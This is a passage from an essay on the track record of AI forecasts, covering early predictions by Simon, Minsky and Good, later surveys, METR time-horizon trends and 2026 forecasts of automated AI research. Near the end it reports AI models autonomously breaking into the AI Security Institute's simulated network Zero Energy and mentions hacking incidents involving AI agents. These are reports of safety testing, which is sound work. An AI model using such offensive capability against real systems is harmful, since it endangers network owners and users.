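None of these had happened by 1967. The chess prediction came true thirty years late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov over six games. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out that the computers used were vastly more powerful than those of the 1950s. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an email exchange with a computer scientist, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again for the same reasons. That description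 is generous, given how late the chess prediction came true. But none of the four was a prediction of human-level AI. About that, Simon and Newell said only that machines would be able to handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future".

Good, Simon and Marvin Minsky (a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal) soon gave dates for something closer to human-level AI. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the original statements while studying past forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, which funds research on AI risk.

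| Year | Forecaster | Prediction | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Good | "A really useful artificial brain", if anyone built one within a century | 1972 to 1989 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 |
| 1961 | Minsky | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | Minsky died in 2016 |
| 1962 | Good | A machine with the latent intelligence of "the baby Newton and better" | 1978 |
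| 1965 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" within a generation | About the 1990s |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 |
| 1970 | Minsky, according to *Life* magazine | "A machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" | 1973 to 1978 |

All of these dates have passed, and no machine met the description in time. Minsky's 1961 statement is the hardest to call a failure, because he wrote only that machines "may" surpass people.

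Writers often cite Simon's twenty-year prediction from a book he published in 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. He is not sure that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to describe how people and machines would divide the work in 1980 according to comparative advantage. People would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, including some face-to-face services, some manual work in rough surroundings and some problem solving that nobody had reduced to a program. But a machine that can do every job may be economical to use for only some of them, so this division of work does not weaken Simon's technical claim. Simon was not predicting an intelligence explosion, though, since he expected people still to be doing much of the unstructured problem solving.

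I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion. In 1959 he guessed that somebody would more likely than not build a useful artificial brain within a hundred years, and that if so, it would take about twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5. His central estimate was therefore about 1979, and by 1970 he had moved it to about 1994. The twenty-year estimate was wrong, but the hundred-year period doesn't end until 2059.

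The *Life* quotation is the most dramatic and the least reliable. In the article, the journalist Brad Darrach quotes Minsky as saying that the machine would then educate itself "with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months and have incalculable powers a few months later. This describes Good's intelligence explosion, with the threshold set at the ability of an average person. Minsky vehemently denied saying it and later called the quotation "made up".

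There are good reasons to believe Minsky. Darrach wrote that the Stanford robot Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. He also called Alan Turing "Ronald". One of the robot's developers said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The disputed forecast should not count as evidence of what Minsky expected, but the 1967 prediction in his own book shows that he was optimistic.

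Minsky later said that he had shared McCarthy's "realism" at the time, the view that hard work would produce an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. The earliest use of this line by Minsky that Muehlhauser could find was from 1981, and the earliest similar remark by McCarthy was from 1977, both after the early optimism had failed. McCarthy also seems to have once been more hopeful. According to Moravec, he founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

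### Early doubts and the first AI winter

Some prominent scientists were sceptical from the start. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had helped write the Dartmouth proposal, but in 1961 he said that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, in which no single component did an easily described job. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, listened to McCarthy and Minsky argue for faster progress and said he was "not at all converted". When Minsky bet that an IBM 704 computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked whether he would live that long.

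The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial criticism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He argued that people depend on an unconscious sense of what matters in a situation, which they cannot write down as rules, so programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules would soon reach their limits. AI researchers mostly ridiculed the report. Muehlhauser, who did not expect to be impressed, concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons.

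Governments also lost patience. A US advisory committee reported in 1966 that nobody had produced machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In Britain, the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field in 1973. He judged that its results had fallen far short of what researchers had promised, and blamed "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must search as problems get larger. A chess program that considers 30 moves at each turn must examine 900 sequences of two moves, but 810,000 sequences of four. The British government then stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities. Some historians date the first "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest, from about this time.

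Lighthill was assessing results, so he wrote little in his report about when human-level AI would arrive. A year earlier, the AI researcher Donald Michie had polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field on that question. Of these, 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years.

The first group's prediction had failed by 1992. The second group's deadline was 2022, and hardly anyone claims that human-level AI existed by then, so the largest group appears to have been right. The poll is the best evidence that not everyone in the field shared its leaders' optimism. But it followed several years of disappointing results, and researchers may have been more hopeful in 1960.

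### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The next boom began around 1980 with expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. One, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own. When the Japanese project ended in 1992, its engineers had built experimental parallel computers but not the planned machines that would converse and reason like people.

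Muehlhauser concluded that this boom was mainly about useful, narrow programs rather than human-level AI. The collection of forecasts he examined has only three individual predictions of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992. Senior researchers who remembered the 1960s also warned their colleagues against exaggeration, and they introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel discussion in 1984, near the peak of the boom. The failure of the Fifth Generation project is therefore evidence that AI projects can disappoint, but not that experts repeatedly expected human-level AI within a few years.

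### Forecasts from computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec made two of the three predictions from that period, and the AI scientist David Waltz made the third. Both men extended the trend in computing power to the point where computers would match the human brain. This improved on guessing, because other people could check the trend and the estimate of the brain's computing power.

Moravec later put the brain's capacity at about 10¹⁴ operations a second. By that estimate, the fastest supercomputer of 2008 was already about ten times as powerful as a brain, but nobody knew how to program it to think like one. McCarthy and colleagues had identified the same obstacle in 1955. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, argue that such predictions are valid only if the forecaster shows that building AI requires no new insights, which forecasters often fail to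 do. Moravec did allow time after the hardware arrived. In 1988 he expected robots with human intelligence to be common by 2038.

Two well-known forecasts are due sooner. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Like Good, he expected runaway progress to follow. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The result will depend partly on how long the conversation lasts and how skilled the judge is. Even a clear pass would show only that a machine can imitate a person in conversation, not that it can do AI research.

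### The anniversary meeting in 2006

In July 2006 Dartmouth held a conference to mark the workshop's fiftieth anniversary. Five of the original participants attended, and according to Moor's report they disagreed about the next fifty years. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely by 2056 but not certain. Oliver Selfridge thought computers would not reach it by then. Trenchard More considered it very unlikely that machines would ever match human imagination. Ray Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off. Kurzweil, who also attended, claimed that people could be confident that AI able to pass the Turing test would exist within 25 years, but many in the audience disagreed.

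The participants also answered a poll on when computers would be able to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence". According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, 41% said it would take more than fifty years and another 41% said it would never happen, so at most 18% expected it by 2056. In Michie's poll, well over half had expected adult human-level intelligence within fifty years.

The two results are hard to compare. No one knows how many people answered the 2006 poll, many of them were probably students, and the phrase "every aspect" may have led some to think of consciousness. Experts in a better-documented survey were also pessimistic. AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* reports that 26 technology experts in 2005 gave a median date of 2085 for machines functionally equivalent to the human brain.

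These answers may still be right, since their dates are decades away. But the pessimists foresaw little of what came next. At the same conference, Simon Osindero discussed his work with Geoffrey Hinton on more powerful neural networks, the approach behind all of today's leading AI systems. Moor describes the usefulness of neural networks as a matter of continuing debate.

### Studies of the record

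In the first systematic study, Armstrong and Sotala used 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered from publications since 1950. They found that 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the middle of any range. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more. About a third, 34 of the 95, placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, which gives some support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed had placed it about as far ahead as the rest.

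Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

Their best-known finding was that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, which suggested that knowing about AI was no help. It was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column showing who was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or argument. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong supplied a new breakdown:

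| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although each is small. The differences do not show who is right, because optimists may be more likely to choose the work, as with researchers at AI companies.

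AI Impacts later removed duplicates, predictions that were not about human-level AI, and surveys that the original collection had counted as single predictions, leaving 65 predictions. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that the results depend on how one reads vague statements. Armstrong's method can assign dates fifty years apart to "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years", though the speakers probably meant much the same. Using its own reading, AI Impacts found a median date of 2037 for AI becoming more likely than not, compared with 2030 using Armstrong's. It found almost no correlation between the forecasters' ages and how far ahead they placed AI.

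The re-analysis also compares early predictions with later ones. The median prediction for the whole set was 30 years ahead, and all six predictions made before 1980 were for sooner than that. If early forecasters had been like later ones, the chance of this would have been only about 1.6%, the same as six coin tosses all landing heads. The early predictions therefore seem to have been unusually optimistic, but six are too few to show that forecasters in every period make the same error.

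### How typical the famous predictions were

The best-known predictions came from a very small number of leaders in the field. Muehlhauser counted only five forecasts by the earliest AI scientists among the 65. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and 23 from one set of interviews in 2011 and 2012. A larger collection would not necessarily solve this problem. The one described by AI Impacts (2015) contains about 1,300 predictions, but 888 of them come from a single informal online poll.

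People with exciting expectations are also more likely to publish them. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade later. The comparison is rough, but the gap fits the idea that cautious researchers mostly keep quiet until asked. Most early papers on AI contained no forecast, so historians who quote only the boldest forecasts make the field look more foolish than it was.

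This defence is limited because Simon, Minsky and McCarthy were not fringe figures, and Shannon was the only clearly pessimistic early AI scientist Muehlhauser could find in the time he had. Muehlhauser guessed that he might have believed the optimists if he had studied the field for less than 15 hours and talked mostly to them. With more than 40 hours, he thought he would probably have come closer to Shannon's view. He acknowledged that he was judging with hindsight.

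### From past failures to present forecasts

Until human-level AI exists, every prediction of its arrival whose date has passed must have been wrong. This would be true whether it was going to arrive in 2030 or 2130, so an unbroken run of failures is poor evidence of which date is right. A sceptic who said each year that current forecasts would fail like the old ones would have been right for decades, but might use the same argument in the year before human-level AI arrived.

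The failures are still some evidence that the problem is hard. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate of how much they should lower the probability of success. Suppose each year since 1956 had the same unknown chance of producing human-level AI, and every possible value of that chance was equally plausible at first. After 20 years without success, the probability of success within the next 20 would have been 20/41, or about 49%. After 70 years it is 20/91, or about 22%. The long failure should make people more doubtful of current forecasts, but not certain that they are wrong. The rule also ignores everything researchers have learned about AI since 1956, so it is only a starting point.

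Forecasters in 1957 had very little evidence. Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful programs of the kind he had in mind. His examples included one that distinguished the letters O and A, one that designed small electric motors and one that played a fair game of checkers. From these, he and his colleagues inferred that the same principles would soon cover most of human thought. Many of them believed that chess contained the essence of intelligence, so a machine that mastered it would be close to mastering everything else. They were wrong, since Deep Blue later beat Kasparov but could do almost nothing besides play chess.

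Today's forecasters can study systems that already write most of the code at an AI company, and METR has measured how the pace of progress there has changed. Because they have this evidence, the failure of Simon's forecast is a weak argument against theirs. But they could still make the same kind of mistake, which Dreyfus called the "first-step fallacy", the belief that success with a simple system is the first step towards an intelligent one. Someone who assumes that AI will soon master research judgement because it has mastered coding could be making this mistake. The early record is most relevant to forecasts that depend on an untested assumption of this kind.

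Armstrong and Sotala also explain why expertise helped so little. Experts tend to judge well when they make similar judgements repeatedly, can break a problem into parts, and quickly find out whether they were right. Somebody predicting the first human-level AI has almost none of these advantages. Forecasters can now get feedback on smaller steps, such as when AI will be able to do a particular task. Levermore (2023) compared some expert forecasts from 2016 with what happened, and judged that AI had progressed faster than expected at writing text and code but slower at playing games and in robotics. Such a record is more useful than a list of missed dates for human-level AI because it can include successes and show errors in both directions.

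### The record of the sceptics

Sceptics made mistakes too, but these are harder to count because a prediction that something will never happen has no deadline. For example, those who doubted machine translation were right about the near future but wrong about what was possible. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that computers could not translate because translation needs intuition, and the American committee was correct in 1966 that no useful system was in prospect. By 2006, according to Moor, statistical methods could translate between Arabic and English with reasonable accuracy, even though nobody on the research team spoke Arabic.

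Dreyfus had mixed success with chess. He was right that in 1965 no program could play a decent game, and he enjoyed telling how a ten-year-old had beaten the leading one. Two years later he lost to Mac Hack, a program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He protested, fairly, that he had never said a computer could not play chess. But his theory of expertise was a poor guide to how chess programs would improve. He thought human experts see at once which possibilities matter instead of searching through them all. Even if that is true of people, a machine did not need human intuition to win, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by searching.

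Shannon and Dreyfus did better than Taube because they criticised particular methods. When Dreyfus wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something, he usually meant one programmed with the techniques of the time, and neural networks later succeeded at many tasks where those techniques had failed. A similar argument today would have to identify something that current methods cannot learn. Research judgement is an obvious candidate, but AI has already measurably improved at choosing experiments, which is evidence against a permanent limit.

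## Why the date is hard to forecast

Forecasters today have far better evidence than Simon had in 1957, but their dates still differ by decades. In November 2026 one group expected AI to take over AI research during 2027. In a survey earlier that year, the median expert expected AI to start outperforming most top professionals in about 2050. The gap partly reflects disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but the two groups were also predicting different events.

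### Forecasts of different events

The AI Futures Project mainly tries to forecast when AI research will be fully automated, a milestone it calls the superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

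The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and studies how well they predict, uses a much broader target. AI must be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. The experts' answers therefore imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of that 80%.

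Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and update forecasts, has two well-known questions about when general AI will arrive. To count as "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a form of Turing test, do well on a school maths exam and a test of language understanding, and learn an old video game. At the end of July 2026, the median forecast for this was August 2028. To count as the "first general AI system", the AI must also pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it, and assemble a complicated model car. The median forecast for this was October 2032. Assembling the car requires robotics, so AI could take over AI research years before it met the second definition.

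AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other respondents, who were asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave a 50% chance by 2116.

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Slow adoption cannot explain the 69-year gap between the answers about tasks and occupations, because both questions were about what machines could do, whether or not anybody used them. The gap seems to come from the wording. Perhaps people who read "task" think of something like writing a program, while people who read "occupation" think of a surgeon's whole career. The answers were also unstable. A year earlier, the same two questions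 had produced dates of 2060 and 2164.

| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass four tests of language, maths and game playing | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass harder tests and assemble a model car | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
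| AI Impacts, 2023 | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

Only the first of these is an automation threshold for AI research, and none is a feedback threshold. The different definitions explain only part of the gap between the dates. If AI took over AI research in 2027 and an explosion followed, AI would probably beat professionals in most other desk jobs soon afterwards. Anyone who forecasts 2050 for those jobs must therefore doubt either that AI research will be automated so early or that an explosion would follow.

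### Small changes to a trend

Many forecasts start from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR gives models software tasks that take people different amounts of time, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-3.5 had a time horizon of about 30 seconds and GPT-4 had one of 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

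The horizon's doubling time depends on which years and tasks are counted. METR's original data, from March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), published that August, gives a doubling time of about 185 days during 2024 and 135 days during 2025. After revising its tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, and noted that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

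Suppose AI could automate AI research once its horizon reached one work-year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, so it would have to double about 7.4 times. If the requirement were three work-years, it would have to double about nine times.

| Time per doubling | Horizon of one work-year | Horizon of three work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Late 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| Four months | Mid-2028 | Early 2029 |
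| 207 days, close to the original seven months | Spring 2030 | Early 2031 |

This example shows how sensitive the date is to the assumptions and is not a forecast. Nobody has shown that a horizon of one or three work-years would be enough for an intelligence explosion. The dates span more than three years, even though they all use the same starting point and a doubling time that METR's data could support.

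The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach one work-year in December 2028 starting from the lower figure, or in September 2027 starting from the higher.

The date depends even more on whether doubling times shrink or grow. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches one work-year in late 2027. If each takes 10% more time, it gets there in mid-2029. A few years of noisy data cannot rule out either pattern. The required success rate also affects the date. If a model's horizon at 80% success were a fifth of its horizon at 50%, requiring 80% would delay the date by about nine months, assuming four months per doubling.

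The AI Futures Project originally used time horizons to forecast when its automated coder milestone would be reached. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in this method. They did not know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added that disagreement about whether the time horizon trend will keep getting steeper can lead to vastly different dates.

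They now prefer to extrapolate from coding uplift, meaning how much faster AI makes software engineers. They subtract one from the uplift, estimate how quickly the result doubles, and continue the trend until it reaches the level they expect of an automated coder. This avoids the question of task length, but a small error in the estimate of today's uplift can still shift the forecast by months. Suppose an automated coder would make engineers ten times as fast, so the target is 9. If today's uplift is twofold, the current value is 1, and reaching 9 takes 3.2 doublings. If today's uplift is 1.4-fold, the current value is 0.4, and reaching 9 takes 4.5 doublings. At six months per doubling, the two forecasts differ by about eight months. Technical workers in the METR survey mentioned earlier reported gains ranging from 1.4-fold to twofold.

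### Test scores and real research

METR's tasks are a further problem. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Opus 4.6 also solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures to use in judging the model's upper limit. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

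METR has since extended the test and published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a work week and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. This is second-hand, but consistent with the middle row of the table above. Going from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in a model released in September is about 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. The tasks changed in between, so the agreement may be partly luck.

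Longer tasks do not make the test more like real research. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to differences that METR itself had listed. A computer can score every task automatically, which leaves little room for judgement. None involves working with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalise a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the results show almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That is too strong for AI research, much of which is engineering, but his list is a good guide to what an extrapolation leaves out.

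METR's new tests include some of the work that earlier tests left out. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by letting it try many solutions and rewarding the ones that work. This is much harder for tasks such as choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was right.

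The same gap appears in ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff had to do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's capabilities index.

The best evidence about real research comes from OpenAI's internal records. According to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of agents working alone rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

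Optimists and sceptics can both cite these OpenAI figures. Fitting a simple curve to the four success rates gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend. But two hours is only about an eighteenth of a work week. If AI had to reach the same time horizon on real research as on METR's tasks, it would be four doublings behind, or nearly a year and a half at four months per doubling.

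The same curve suggests that the horizon at 80% success hardly grew. This is a long extrapolation from four numbers, but it agrees with Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would imply. Agents' ability to complete longer tasks seems to be improving faster than their reliability on short ones. Which trend matters more depends on how easily a laboratory can detect failures. An agent that succeeds half the time is very useful if a quick test catches every failure, but it may save little time if a person has to check each result by hand.

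Even with a perfect measure of research ability, forecasters could not date a feedback threshold and could disagree by years about when it was crossed, because the crossing can at first look like ordinary progress. Burtsev argues that to date the threshold, researchers would have to estimate how strong the feedback is and how much harder research becomes across several generations of models.

### Forecasts that change events

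Predictions about AI affect the people who build it and pay for it. *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express reports that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in hopes of continuing METR's curve. A forecast of rapid progress can therefore help fund that progress. If investors lost confidence in the curve, spending might fall, and that alone might slow progress.

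Forecasts of danger can instead slow AI development. After several hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown by all leading developers. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. How long such pauses last depends on politics, competition and further incidents, none of which forecasters can predict from trends in AI capabilities.

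Most published dates leave out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of 2027 assumes no substantial slowdown of this kind, and they published it partly to argue for one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will automate AI research in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it that year. The overall chance is then 45%. The forecaster could truthfully call automation in 2027 likely or unlikely, depending on whether they assume no slowdown. If a slowdown happened and AI research was not automated that year, many critics would probably count the 60% forecast as a failure, which would be unfair because it assumed no slowdown.

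### Errors in both directions

Early predictions of human-level AI all gave dates that were too early. Recent forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress, and in 2026 most of the notable misses were underestimates.

METR's Ajeya Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already seemed much too conservative. She did not take the estimate literally because its confidence interval was so wide, but the previous best had been about five hours, from a model released only two and a half months earlier. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon really is about a work week, it reached the top of her range months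 before the end of the year.

The UK's AI Security Institute made a similar mistake about AI's ability to hack. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into its target. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none.

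Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error made the test easier than the institute intended, because it gave the models more access to internal systems at the start, though no login details. The result therefore does not strictly disprove the prediction about the test as designed. But the institute also acknowledged that progress in hacking during 2026 had generally outrun its forecasts, even though it kept revising them upward, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”, cel mai dificil test*, a Romanian report on its findings.

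Larger groups of experts have also been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute judged in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is only a moderate reason to suspect that the panel's date of 2050 is too late, because experts could underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right about how little benchmarks matter for whole occupations.

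The acceleration at Anthropic surprised people who study it full time. Thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate was a factor of 1.9.

Greenblatt had earlier made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress. He had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, and thought the time horizon might reach eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached about three hours. He judged that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

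*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred at first. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable quantities had advanced at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By November 2026, one of those quantities was ahead of the scenario. If METR is right, AI now makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, a level that Lifland and colleagues place five months ahead of *AI 2027*. However, Naam finds the scenario far too optimistic about the length of real research tasks, and says the gap is growing. Whether *AI 2027* was too fast or too slow therefore depends on which predictions are graded.

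These reversals suggest that any single forecast is less stable than its stated precision implies. Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in one update, mainly because of one report. His colleague Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to acceleration as strong as METR found. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Thezvi argues that people who changed their forecasts this much must have ignored earlier evidence, since the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. This criticism is partly fair, but companies have reasons to exaggerate, so it was also reasonable to wait for an outside check before believing them.

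### Fast, slow and agnostic forecasts

People who expect automation in 2027 or 2028 can point to a measured change of pace, which earlier optimists could not. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR concluded other explanations, such as extra hiring, new data and a research breakthrough, might have started Anthropic's acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. But because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders have to take METR's word that AI caused most of the acceleration. The extrapolation also does not need to be exact for the date to be close. Chan and colleagues cite tentative projections that by mid-2028 AI will complete AI research projects lasting months, which is later than Lifland and colleagues expect but still very soon.

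Others accept much of this evidence but draw a weaker conclusion. Thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half and, barring a slowdown, would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Tom Davidson, whose earlier model used an interval instead of a single threshold, separates the date of automation from the chance of an explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that the evidence strongly favours earlier automation but only moderately favours an explosion afterwards. He divides the feedback loop into three steps:

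1. More capable AI supplies more research labour. He thinks this step is much stronger than he had believed.
2. More labour increases the total research effort. Progress has roughly doubled without running into a shortage of computing power, which rules out the most pessimistic views of that bottleneck. The shortage could still appear later, so he changed his mind only slightly.
3. More research effort produces more capable AI. Some recent progress came more easily than he had expected, so this step also looks somewhat stronger.

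Given Davidson's distinction, a correct forecast that AI will automate AI research in 2027 would provide little evidence about whether an explosion follows in 2028 or at all, since the second step could weaken just as AI takes over the remaining work.

Naam makes the best case for slower progress. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to mark them, and that forecasters relied on them for lack of anything better. He thinks forecasters should instead use the data OpenAI and Google have now published on how their staff use AI. By his account, the data show impressive abilities that fall far short of the influential forecasts. His argument is strong on how capable AI is now, but weaker on how fast it is improving. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months. METR found the acceleration at Anthropic, which has not published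 comparable figures and supplies little of Naam's data. He concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's September essay, calls himself agnostic. He found the argument well made but dependent on many assumptions, and thinks people will have to wait and see. That is hard to dispute while reasonable inputs lead to answers years apart. He also doubts that the answer matters much in practice, because he thinks AI is improving so quickly that it will probably be far beyond people in most respects by 2040 even without an explosion. This is less convincing, because governments that had until 2040 could test several approaches to regulation and correct their mistakes, which they could not do if most of the change came in 2028.

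### Measurements that would narrow the range

The most informative number would be AI's success rate on real research tasks, reported regularly for a fixed mix of work. OpenAI's figures are a start. On tasks of four to eight hours, the odds of success grew about 3.6-fold between March and October. If the odds kept growing at that pace, agents would succeed about two thirds of the time by May 2027 and almost 90% of the time by December. If the success rate instead stalled near half, Naam's view would look much stronger. Even 90% success on a day's work would not show that AI could run a project lasting months, so companies would also need to report success rates on longer tasks, with researchers judging the results.

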